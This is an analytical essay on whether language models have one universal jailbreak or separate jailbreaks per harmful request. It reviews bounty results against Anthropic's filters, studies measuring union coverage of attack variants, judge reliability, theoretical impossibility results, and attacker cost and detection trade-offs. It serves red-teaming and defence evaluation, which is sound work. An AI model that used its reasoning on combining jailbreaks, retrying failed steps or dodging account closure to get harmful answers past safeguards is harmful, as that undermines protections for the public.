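This argument proves that such a list exists and gives a way to find one. If the expected number missed is at most 0.75, a random set of 17 has at least a 25% chance of missing nothing. Someone who knew the mixture would need to draw about four sets or fewer, on average, to find one that misses nothing.

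Lipton and Young prove a more general version and call the result a "dovetailing set". They are mainly interested in finding a small set of computer programs such that, for every input, at least one handles it well. They mention a later paper that finds such sets greedily, by making the best available choice at each step.

A greedy search first picks the jailbreak that defeats the most requests, then the one that defeats the most of those remaining, and so on. If v is 0.25, each step removes at least a quarter of the remaining requests, because we can give those requests equal weight and the others none. At most 75 requests are left after one step, then 56, 42, 31, 23, 17, 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and none. So 14 jailbreaks are enough, three fewer than the number of random draws needed.

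The required number grows slowly with the length of the list. At the same v, 33 random draws are enough for 10,000 requests, about twice as many as for 100 requests. But this bound is only useful if v is reasonably large. If each of 100 requests needs its own jailbreak, v is 0.01 and the random-draw argument gives an upper bound of 459 jailbreaks, although 100 would be enough.

A list of 14 or 17 jailbreaks is still not one jailbreak. Testers have to measure whether real jailbreaks overlap enough to make a short list possible.

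### 36 variants on three small models

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured union coverage and the best single rate on the same tests in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a study separate from the MLCommons benchmark. They varied two settings of one attack method, with six values for each, to get 36 variants. They ran each variant once on each of 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and an automatic classifier judged the 3,600 responses from each model.

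| Model | Best single variant | Mean of the 36 variants | Requests defeated by at least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, every request had a jailbreak among the 36 variants, but the best variant failed on 19 requests. So the per-request claim is true for this model and the single-jailbreak claim is false, at least if each variant counts as one jailbreak. On the other two models, both claims are false for these variants, since 15 requests on Qwen3-0.6B and 57 on Llama-3.1-8B had no jailbreak among them.

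The n/N bound guarantees only that some variant defeated at least three of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B. The best variant defeated 81, so the successes overlapped heavily. A group of six variants that share a setting defeated 96 requests. Adding one variant for each of the other four requests makes ten variants that together defeat all 100, so the cover number for Mistral-7B is between 2 and 10.

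Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest success rate for a best single variant, 17%, but the largest relative increase when the other variants were added. All 36 together defeated two and a half times as many requests as the best one alone. A developer who looked only at the 17% would underestimate how many requests someone with all 36 could defeat.

Maple and colleagues also tried three versions of another method on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B, allowing one, two or three rounds of attack. On Mistral-7B with one round, the versions defeated 19, 17 and 24 requests, and together they defeated 48 different requests. The combined total could have been as low as 24, if the best version had defeated everything the others did, or as high as 60, if no two had defeated the same request, so the versions mostly worked on different requests.

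With three rounds, the best version defeated 69 requests, and at least one version defeated 88. The best version's share of that total rose from 50% to 78%, and on Qwen3-0.6B it rose from 53% to 81%. More rounds helped each version defeat more requests and made their successes overlap more, so testers who allow little effort may exaggerate how much jailbreaks differ.

Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish union coverage along with the rate for each variant. They say the strongest objection is that the highest single rate already shows what an attacker can do. That is a good objection if the attacker has to commit to one variant, but an attacker who can switch between variants achieves the union coverage, which can't be calculated from the separate rates.

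### How much of the gap is luck?

Union coverage gives an attacker more attempts. In Maple and colleagues' main test, the best variant got one attempt at each request, while union coverage included 36. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, some of the union's extra successes could come from trying again.

If a jailbreak has an independent 81% chance of working each time someone tries it on a request, one try per request would defeat about 81 of 100 requests, two tries about 96 and three about 99. A single jailbreak used repeatedly could therefore produce similar figures to the 36 variants on Mistral-7B. Running the best variant 36 times on each request would show how much of the gap comes from differences between variants.

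Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating a request can make a large difference even without a jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, and none succeeded in the baseline test according to their stricter judge. When they sent each unchanged request 100 times, half of the requests had at least one success according to the same judge, though the responses included incoherent and unrelated text.

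They also warn that choosing among many responses can amplify a judge's mistakes. For example, if a judge has an independent 1% chance of counting each failure as a success, a request that withstood all 36 variants would still have about a 30% chance of appearing defeated.

Maple and colleagues' results suggest that their judge wasn't making random mistakes at that rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 variants produced 2,400 responses in total, and the judge flagged none of them as successful. But those responses may have been easy to recognise as failures, and the judge could still have made mistakes on responses that came closer to answering.

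The three models are also small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because testing so many variants on them would cost too much. A small model may lack defences that a larger product has, but it may also be too weak to respond to a jailbreak in the intended way. That might be why Qwen3-0.6B held up better than Mistral-7B against the 36 variants, although Maple and colleagues describe Mistral-7B as better aligned.

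Results for frontier models look very different. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed the response was harmful. The most successful family of attacks defeated 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1.

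These are rates for whole search methods, which write new text for each request, so even the best single text may have defeated far less than 8% of the list. The totals also limit union coverage. The judges confirmed 1,315 successes on Opus 4.8 across four families, which would cover only 16.8% of the list even if each was on a different request. The same calculation gives at most 7.9% for Fable 5 and 16.4% for Fable 5.1, which faced only two of the families.

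So at least 83% of the requests had no confirmed jailbreak on each model. The test may have missed some successes, because the five judges saw only responses that an automatic scorer had first flagged, and Franco treats the rates as lower bounds. More effort or better methods would probably defeat more requests. But this test provides no evidence that every request has a jailbreak on these models, whereas on Mistral-7B, 36 variants of one method were enough to find a jailbreak for every request.

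### Anthropic's bounty, question by question

Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty on an early version of Anthropic's filters. It had only ten questions, but the attackers were human and the prizes encouraged them to look for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, and the team received 113 reports. The analysis covers 85 of these, after excluding 17 that the reviewers ruled not applicable, nine about the wrong subject and two that resubmissions had replaced.

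The team graded each answer against a checklist of what an unrestricted model tends to include, with one threshold at half that model's level of detail and another at a similar level.

With half the detail required, at least four reports got an answer to the hardest question and more than 30 got an answer to the easiest, so every question had a jailbreak. No report got answers to all ten questions, but nine reports got answers to more than six, so the best report got seven, eight or nine.

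These figures also put the cover number between two and four, because the best report missed at most three of the ten questions and other reports answered each of those. That is much closer to one jailbreak than the per-request claim requires. An attacker with the right reports could have had all ten answers at that level of detail, even though nobody won the top prize.

No single report contained answers to more than five questions at a similar level of detail. Because a real attacker can combine jailbreaks, the team also pooled each participant's reports, but the highest total was only six. This leaves open whether every request has a jailbreak that elicits that much detail.

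The half-detail results may overstate the attackers' success. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unrestricted model's. Some participants asked about something more innocent than the original question, and others got long answers that happened to match many items on the checklist. In one example, a submitted answer scored 8 out of 12 and an unrestricted model's answer scored 10, but the team judged the submitted answer less helpful for doing harm.

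This affects the per-request claim most at the hardest question. If answers to that question passed only because of flaws in the checklist, the question would have no real jailbreak and the claim would be false.

The rules could also have made the attackers look weaker. Participants were paid when an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to work for more. They might have answered more questions in similar detail if the prize had required it. But they could also resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, which an ordinary attacker couldn't do.

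One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a setup error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after a filter had flagged the answer. They did not treat this as a jailbreak of the filters, though an attacker would still have benefited from it.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogged about the results, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. Willison argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

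The half-detail results support this, since every question had an answer from at least one participant. The payment rules were broader than the goal, because the bounty rose with the number of questions answered. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Reporting only that participants found no universal jailbreak therefore leaves out how much they did get. The finding also applies only to this bounty, since red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in later ones.

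### One change that fools most images

Moving from "each" to "one" very nearly worked in an older case from image recognition. An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. Researchers had found that slightly changing a picture's pixels could make a classifier give the wrong label, but they calculated a separate change, or perturbation, for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one perturbation could work on all images.

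"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) reports that a single perturbation can change the label a classifier gives to most images. For each of six classifiers, the researchers calculated one perturbation from 10,000 images and added it to 50,000 others. It changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the classifier. The perturbation was hard to see because it changed pixel values by at most 10, while the largest value in an average image is about 250.

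If we knew only that each of the 50,000 images had its own perturbation, the n/N bound would guarantee just a perturbation that worked on one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations that each worked on roughly 39,000 to 47,000 of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the classifiers' decision boundaries, the borders between images that get different labels. On one classifier, their perturbation fooled 85% of images, while random perturbations of the same size fooled 10%. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would need to be about as large as a random one that works, at least ten times the size they used.

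To test the explanation, they calculated the smallest perturbation for each of many images and found that most pointed in a limited set of directions. A random change restricted to 100 of those directions fooled nearly 38% of new images. So the perturbations made for different images had a lot in common.

The method for building the universal perturbation resembles merging jailbreaks. It went through the images one at a time and, whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, added the smallest change that would make it work there. It also scaled the total back whenever it became too large. Either step could undo an earlier success, so the method went through the images several times and stopped once the perturbation worked on a large enough share of them. Because the merging was imperfect, the final perturbation worked on most images but not all.

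We can't assume that jailbreaks share as much structure, because the image experiments counted any change of label as a success, which is a much lower standard than getting a detailed answer to a harmful question. But a similar test is useful here. If one jailbreak works on many requests that weren't used to make it, those requests probably share a weakness that a list of separate jailbreaks would not have revealed.

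Even this paper confuses two claims when it describes its result. The experiment measured the share of images fooled, which was more than 90% for the two most vulnerable classifiers. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that "for any natural image in the validation set", adding the perturbation fools these classifiers more than nine times out of ten. Read literally, that means each image has a better than 90% chance of getting a new label, although an image that withstood the perturbation once would withstand it again.

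Whether a perturbation counted as *universal* also depended on how many images the researchers required it to fool and how large they allowed it to be. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a later survey, therefore suggests the more precise name "(δ,η)-universal perturbations", which includes both limits.

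## What can a red team's tests establish?

A red team can prove either claim about a fixed list of requests by producing enough successes. It can't refute either one by failing, because a jailbreak it never tried might work. For an open-ended class, such as every dangerous question about chemistry, tests can't prove either claim, but they can support an estimate of how many requests a jailbreak defeats.

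### Proof and refutation on a fixed list

For a list of ten requests, one success on each proves the per-request claim, no matter which jailbreaks worked. If the same jailbreak produced all ten successes, they also prove the single-jailbreak claim. In both cases, the proof is ten answers that an expert can read and check.

Failures prove much less. If jailbreak A fails on request 7, then A isn't universal, but jailbreak B might be.

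| Claim about the ten requests | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A defeats every request | Ten successes with A | One failure of A |
| Some jailbreak defeats every request | Ten successes with the same jailbreak | At least one failure for every possible jailbreak |
| Every request has a jailbreak | One success on each request | One request on which every possible jailbreak fails |

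Nobody can try every possible jailbreak. Vassilev (2025) points out in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that a real model limits the length of its inputs, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but no organisation has the resources to test them all.

A developer could refute both claims with a proof about the system's design, without testing. For example, a system that refuses everything has no jailbreaks. For a system that answers ordinary questions, the proof would have to cover every input it accepts.

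If the class of requests is open-ended, testers can't prove either claim by collecting successes, because there will always be requests they haven't tried.

### Existing, found and not found

"A universal jailbreak exists", "someone has found one" and "nobody found one in 3,000 hours" are three different statements. Finding one proves that it exists, but one may still exist even if nobody has found it. Whether anyone finds one in 3,000 hours also depends on who searches, what tools they have and what they are paid for.

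A red team's failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't establish that none exists. In a public demo in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a Claude model protected by filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't change the filters during the demo, so that jailbreak would presumably have worked from the first day, and a claim on the fifth day that none existed would have been false.

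The four winners also illustrate the gap between the two claims:

- One team used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. This proves both claims for the eight questions.
- One participant's jailbreak was borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one the participant had to supply parts of the answer.
- Two participants got all eight answers without a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, they used "multiple individual jailbreaks". Each of them proved that every question on the list had a jailbreak, but not that one jailbreak defeated them all.

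Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Different people won the two prizes, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, including extra awards.

The demo's 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, only a little more than the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader made the demo easier in one respect by telling participants whether each answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that fixing them would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

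### Four sets of filters and one footnote

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack four successive sets of Anthropic's filters, each time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks again count as high-risk if they got more than five answers at half the detail.

| Filters | Queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks that got all eight answers | Reported time to find an attack |
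|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| First successor | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Intermediate version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None, even at half the detail | 30 hours for the high-risk attack |

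For the two older systems, at least one attack got all eight answers. Both claims are therefore true for those questions at half the detail, provided the graders were right and each attack counts as one jailbreak.

Participants in the bounty on the intermediate version found no universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, outside experts did. The bounty result showed what its participants could do with the time and tools they had, not that no universal jailbreak existed.

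Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The footnote shows that this kind of bounty can miss universal jailbreaks, though it gives no reason to think that outside experts broke this version too.

The result is also weaker statistical evidence than the hours of testing suggest. Against the previous generation, red-teamers found one universal jailbreak for every 174,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 on average, and none about 32% of the time. So finding none doesn't by itself show that the final filters are harder to beat than the oldest ones. The high-risk attacks are slightly better evidence. At the old rate, we would expect 3.7 of them, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, because red-teamers learn from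 earlier attempts, but they still show that finding no universal jailbreak establishes little.

The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Before testing the intermediate version, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones, with their grading checklists, to practise on. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and reduced the pay for attacks that answered fewer questions. The higher reward for universal jailbreaks makes it more impressive that later tests found none. But the lower pay for partial ones may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that got six or seven answers, so the count of high-risk attacks could have fallen even if the filters hadn't improved.

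We don't know whether each of the eight questions has a jailbreak against the final version. The only high-risk attack on that version got answers to six or seven of them, so at least six have a jailbreak. The published results are counted by attack, not by question, so they don't show whether anyone got an answer to the others.

### What a perfect score supports

Tests on a short list can support a conclusion about a larger class if the testers draw the requests at random. Suppose they fix a jailbreak, draw k requests, and the jailbreak works on all of them. If it works on a share p of the whole class, the chance of a perfect score is pᵏ. We can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The boundary is where pᵏ = 0.05, which gives

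p = 0.05^(1/k)

If a jailbreak works on all ten requests tested, the 95% lower bound on its true success rate is 74%, because a jailbreak that worked on only 74% of the class of requests would succeed on all ten about one time in 20.

The bound assumes that the testers chose the jailbreak before drawing the requests. If they instead report the best of 1,000 jailbreaks, a cautious correction is to replace 0.05 with 0.05/1,000.

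| Perfect score | Lower bound for one jailbreak chosen in advance | Lower bound for the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 14% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 37% |
| 72 of 72 | 96% | 87% |

A jailbreak that answers all five questions in a bounty might work on only slightly more than half of similar requests, even if the organisers drew the questions at random. More successes raise the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate, but the bound never reaches 100%. Getting it to 99% takes 299 successes in a row, and 99.9% takes 2,995.

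The same formula works for the per-request claim if p is the share of requests for which the team can find a jailbreak with a given amount of effort. If a team draws ten requests at random and finds a separate jailbreak for each, then with 95% confidence at least 74% of the requests in the class have one. This bound doesn't need the correction for trying many jailbreaks, since the team may try as many as it likes on each request, so the per-request claim is easier to support with a small test.

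Testers can do a similar calculation from failures if they draw jailbreaks at random, as FAR.AI did for 1,000 of its 1,500. If none of 1,000 is universal, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the jailbreaks in the pool are universal. But a pool of a million could still contain almost 3,000 universal jailbreaks, and the bound doesn't cover jailbreaks outside the pool.

Most bounties use hand-picked questions, so even these bounds don't apply. Organisers tend to choose questions that are clearly harmful and easy to grade. Developers may have defended those questions especially well, in which case a perfect score would understate how widely a jailbreak works. But the questions could also be easier than usual, for instance if the answers are in textbooks, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

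Similar questions also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Ten wordings of one question are closer to one observation than to ten, and one success in one trial gives a lower bound of only 5% on the jailbreak's success rate. All eight questions in Anthropic's demo were about chemical weapons, so the universal jailbreak found there might not work on questions about biology.

### How many tries?

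A red team has to report how many tries each cell in its success table represents, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. If a jailbreak works with probability p on each try, independently of the other tries, the chance that it works at least once in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Allowing more tries per request makes both claims easier to prove, because another try can turn a refusal into a success but can't undo a success. Suppose a red team tests the single-jailbreak claim on ten requests, using a jailbreak that has a 5% chance of working on each try. With one try per request, the chance of getting all ten answers is about one in ten trillion. With 100 tries per request, the same jailbreak on the same model has about a 94% chance of getting all ten.

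With no limit on tries, both claims become almost trivial. If every harmful request has even a tiny chance of getting an answer on each try, repeating it will eventually work, so repetition is one jailbreak that defeats every request.

The number of tries needed for a perfect score usually depends on the hardest request. If one of the ten requests has only a 0.01% chance of success per try, an attacker needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of succeeding on it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds this pattern in an experiment with 400 harmful prompts. After about 10,000 tries, most prompts had succeeded at least once, and the hardest ones determined how the overall success rate approached 100%. Some prompts had still not succeeded. They might succeed on a later try, but if any of them never would, the per-request claim is false.

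The same doubt applies to the test in which Nguyen and colleagues sent each request 100 times without changing it. According to one judge, half of the requests never succeeded. Under the 5% rule, a request that fails 100 times in a row could still succeed on up to 3% of tries, so the test neither proves nor refutes the claim that every request on the list would eventually get an answer.

A limit on tries can also change which jailbreak looks best. On the model Vicuna-7B, one of the attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested defeated 64% of requests and another defeated 32%. After they changed the search procedures so that each attack could use at most five responses per request, the first defeated 16% and the second 66%.

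### What counts as success?

The same responses can prove a claim under one rule for success and fail to prove it under another. Nguyen and colleagues used three automatic judges. The most lenient counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another, a trained classifier, scored responses for risk. The strictest, a language model, checked whether responses were specific and convincing.

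The attack ranked first of the eight by the phrase check, with a score of 96.0%, and last by the language model, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of its final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only restated the request.

In the experiment with 100 tries per request, at least one try succeeded on every request according to the phrase check, on 80% according to the classifier and on 50% according to the language model. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, though without a formal standard. Asking 100 times is therefore a universal jailbreak for this list if the phrase check is used to judge success, but it works on half the requests if the language model is used.

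The results for Vicuna show that the judges can also disagree about which attack is universal:

| Judge | Attacks that defeated all 50 requests | Best attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase check | Two | 100% |
| Trained classifier | None | 80% |
| Language model | One, different from those two | 100% |

The two attacks that scored 100% on the phrase check scored only 6% and 64% with the language-model judge. The judge gave another attack the highest possible score on every request, but that attack scored 18% with the classifier. If it really defeated every request, both claims are true for this list, as long as an automated procedure counts as one jailbreak. But the attack used the same language model as the judge to write its prompts, which Nguyen and colleagues warn may bias the result, and nobody had checked the judge against human labels in this experiment.

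Human review can greatly change how many jailbreaks a test appears to have found. *Escaping Alignment* reports an audit of 500 responses in which human reviewers couldn't see the automatic judges' verdicts. The reviewers found only 14% of the responses from one small model that one judge had marked as jailbreaks to be harmful. The figure was 79% for a second judge and 88% for responses that both judges had marked.

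Even 88% is too low for automated judging alone to prove the per-request claim. Suppose each of 50 requests has one response that both judges marked as a success. If each of those successes has an independent 88% chance of being genuine, the chance that all 50 are genuine is about 0.2%. The claim needs only one confirmed success per request, so an expert could check it by reading those 50 responses instead of the thousands that the search produced.

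Refutations can be wrong for the opposite reason, because judges can pass a harmful response as safe. In the same audit, 3% of the responses that both judges passed as safe were harmful, so a row of apparent refusals may contain a successful jailbreak.

### Can theory prove that every request has a jailbreak?

Because tests can't settle the per-request claim for an open-ended class, some researchers have tried mathematics. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every bad behaviour a model can show at all has a prompt that brings it out.

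They give each sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- α is greater than zero. Training has made the bad behaviour rare but not impossible.
- The bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt.
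- The components stay distinguishable. In text that P₋ produces, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Then for any ε greater than zero, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

A prompt changes the weights of the components much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. Each sentence can multiply the odds by about e^β, so making the behaviour rarer gives little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. Even if α is e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion, and β is only 5, the formula gives seven sentences for ε = 0.1.

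The theorem has the same quantifier order as the per-request claim. For every behaviour that meets the assumptions, there is a prompt that elicits it, but different behaviours may need different prompts. Deriving a single jailbreak for all requests would require the much stronger assumption that one bad component covers every harmful request.

This result still doesn't establish the per-request claim, because it is about behaviours rather than individual requests. The experiments measured agreeableness and anti-immigration views, and the scores apply only to the model's next sentence. Getting a model to write a disagreeable sentence is much easier than getting it to write correct instructions for a long technical task it may not know how to do. The researchers also couldn't extract the two components from a real model, so they used specially trained models as substitutes.

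The theorem covers a model whose weights are frozen and whose internal workings nobody alters while it runs. Slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* suggest that altering those workings might fix the weakness. A follow-up, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), shows that methods which do this can guarantee good behaviour within its framework, but make the model less helpful. The improvement in behaviour grows in proportion to the strength of the intervention, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square, so a small intervention may be worthwhile.

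*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) comes closer to a result about individual requests. It divides a prompt into a concept (what the user asks about) and a query (how the user asks). For a given harmful concept, it gives a lower bound on the probability that an attacker can find a query that works. It assumes that safety training hasn't eliminated the harmful answers and that the attacker can shift the model's output by a certain amount. The bound is high unless training has made the model extremely safe on that concept, in which case it may guarantee nothing. Under these assumptions, a jailbreak is likely for many requests, but the result doesn't prove that every request has one.

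Neither theorem deals with separate filters that inspect prompts or answers. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that if training only makes harmful answers less likely, filters with limited computing power may not catch all the harmful answers that remain. In their experiments, stronger filtering reduced the rate of harmful output, but it levelled off above zero for every model. They identified harm by keywords, which is a weak test. And an average rate above zero could come from a few requests that often succeed while all the others fail under every attack.

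*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no efficient prompt filter works. A particular commercial model may not be one of them.

Vassilev concludes from a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that every policy has some prompts that evade it. The proof doesn't support this. It shows that a checker can't verify certain true statements about how long a program must be to output a given prompt, and those statements concern prompts that the policy already blocks. A system that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to the conclusion. Even if the conclusion were true, the prompts that evade different policies could all make the same easy request.

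## Which claim matters more for harm and for defence?

The single-jailbreak claim matters more when an attacker needs many answers to carry out an attack. If one or two answers are enough, or the attacker has the time and skill to find a separate jailbreak for each question, the per-request claim matters more.

### An amateur who needs every step

The case for worrying most about one jailbreak that defeats every request starts with the amateur weapon-maker Sharma and colleagues had in mind. This person needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step and can't check the answers.

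A universal jailbreak provides all of this at once. Sharma and colleagues describe it as turning a model into a version without safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch it went only to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. A universal cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 would give anyone who had it roughly what Anthropic reserved for that group.

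To estimate how much imperfect safeguards help, Sharma and colleagues imagine a process with N steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a step succeeds 95% of the time if the model's answer is as detailed as an unrestricted model's, 50% of the time if it is half as detailed, and 5% of the time otherwise. They give an attacker facing the filters a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The 60% comes from the best participant in Anthropic's first bounty, who got detailed answers to six of the ten questions.

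The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance of completing the process is higher, because a half-detailed answer is sometimes enough. Each step succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, so all ten succeed about 7% of the time. With an unrestricted model, the chance of completing the process is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Steps | Chance of finishing, unrestricted model | Chance of finishing, with filters | Reduction | Reduction if the attacker can retry each failed step once |
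|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold | 13-fold |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, from random sampling of the model. The last column changes one of their assumptions: the attacker notices each failure and can retry that step once with the same chance of success. Most of the protection then disappears. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, and acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some mistakes by asking more questions. But an amateur might not notice a mistake until much later, and repeating a step could take weeks or use up scarce materials.

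The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. The best participant's 60% was a share of questions, and some questions were much harder than others. If no jailbreak could get a detailed answer to the remaining four questions, someone who needed all ten answers could not get them in full detail, but someone who needed only the other six could.

The calculation doesn't depend on how many jailbreaks produced the answers. If the answers are equally good, an attacker with ten separate jailbreaks, one for each step, has the same 60% chance of finishing as an attacker with one universal jailbreak. Any reason to worry more about the universal jailbreak must therefore come from the money or effort it takes, its reliability or the chance of getting caught.

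### What reuse saves

Suppose it takes 20 hours to find one reusable jailbreak, or 5 hours to find a jailbreak for a single question. Someone with 30 questions would spend 20 hours on the reusable jailbreak or 150 hours on separate ones, ignoring the few minutes it takes to use each. The two approaches take the same time for four questions, and separate jailbreaks are faster for fewer than four.

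The attacker needs 150 hours only if each jailbreak works on just one question. If each worked on ten, and no two overlapped, three would cover the list in 15 hours. The per-request claim is true in both cases, so we can't estimate the attacker's work from it alone.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure this work directly as E(r), the total time someone spends evading safeguards to get answers to r requests. In the invented example, E(r) is 20 hours with the reusable jailbreak, however many requests there are, and 5r hours with separate jailbreaks. Red-teamers can measure E(r) without deciding what counts as one jailbreak.

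Clymer and colleagues then add that time, E(r), to the time the project would have taken anyway. If an attacker can use Q answers per week, r answers take r/Q weeks without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them. The attacker's chance of success at the end is the same in both cases. Suppose Q is three and a working week is 40 hours. The 30 questions take 10 weeks without safeguards, 10.5 weeks with the reusable jailbreak and 13.75 weeks with separate ones. The safety benefit of forcing attackers to find separate jailbreaks depends on how many would give up in the extra three weeks, and a determined attacker might not.

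Reuse saves even more work for people who didn't find the jailbreak. If somebody posts it online, the next attacker has almost no work to do, whatever their questions are. A posted list of 30 jailbreaks that each work on one question would help only people who have one of those questions.

### When separate jailbreaks are enough

A single answer from the model can be enough to cause some harms. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this by letting assessors raise a narrow technique's grade if one output is severe enough to require a response by itself. Its example is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. An attacker who gets that from the model doesn't need a jailbreak that also works on other requests.

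Skilled attackers may need few answers even for a long project. An expert who can do 27 of the 30 steps unaided needs help with only three. Getting that help takes 15 hours with separate jailbreaks and 20 with a reusable one. Experts are also better at recognising wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues' argument is about amateurs, and much of it doesn't apply to experts.

Automated search could make separate jailbreaks cheap for everybody, though how cheap depends on the model. FAR.AI estimated that random search finds a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58 on average, so few attackers would bother with separate ones. But on the three Claude models that Franco tested, the best family of automated attacks succeeded on fewer than 9% of requests. Davies expects attackers to develop increasingly sophisticated methods, at least in domains where they are trying hard.

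The main reply is that searching for many jailbreaks is conspicuous. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. Finding 30 separate jailbreaks takes 6,000 attempts, so the attacker has about a 0.25% chance of finishing with the account still open. Finding one reusable jailbreak and using it 30 times takes 830 attempts, which raises the chance to 44%. Someone who copies the reusable jailbreak makes only 30 attempts and has a 97% chance.

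Closing accounts protects less if attackers can open new ones. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer checks users' identities to make that difficult, and has a separate red team measure how long it takes to get around the checks. Closing accounts also does little against an attacker who needs only one answer.

A second reply is that answers gathered separately may be unreliable. Many of the high-scoring answers in Anthropic's first bounty were probably less useful than they looked, and an amateur would have to combine such answers without knowing which to trust. This is a good objection to treating high-scoring answers as real successes, but it applies to reusable jailbreaks too. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that some jailbreaks made the model less able to produce reasonable answers.

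### What a defender has to fix

Blocking a jailbreak that defeats every request removes a large part of the danger at once. If each request instead has its own jailbreak, the defender has many to block, and blocking one may leave the rest working.

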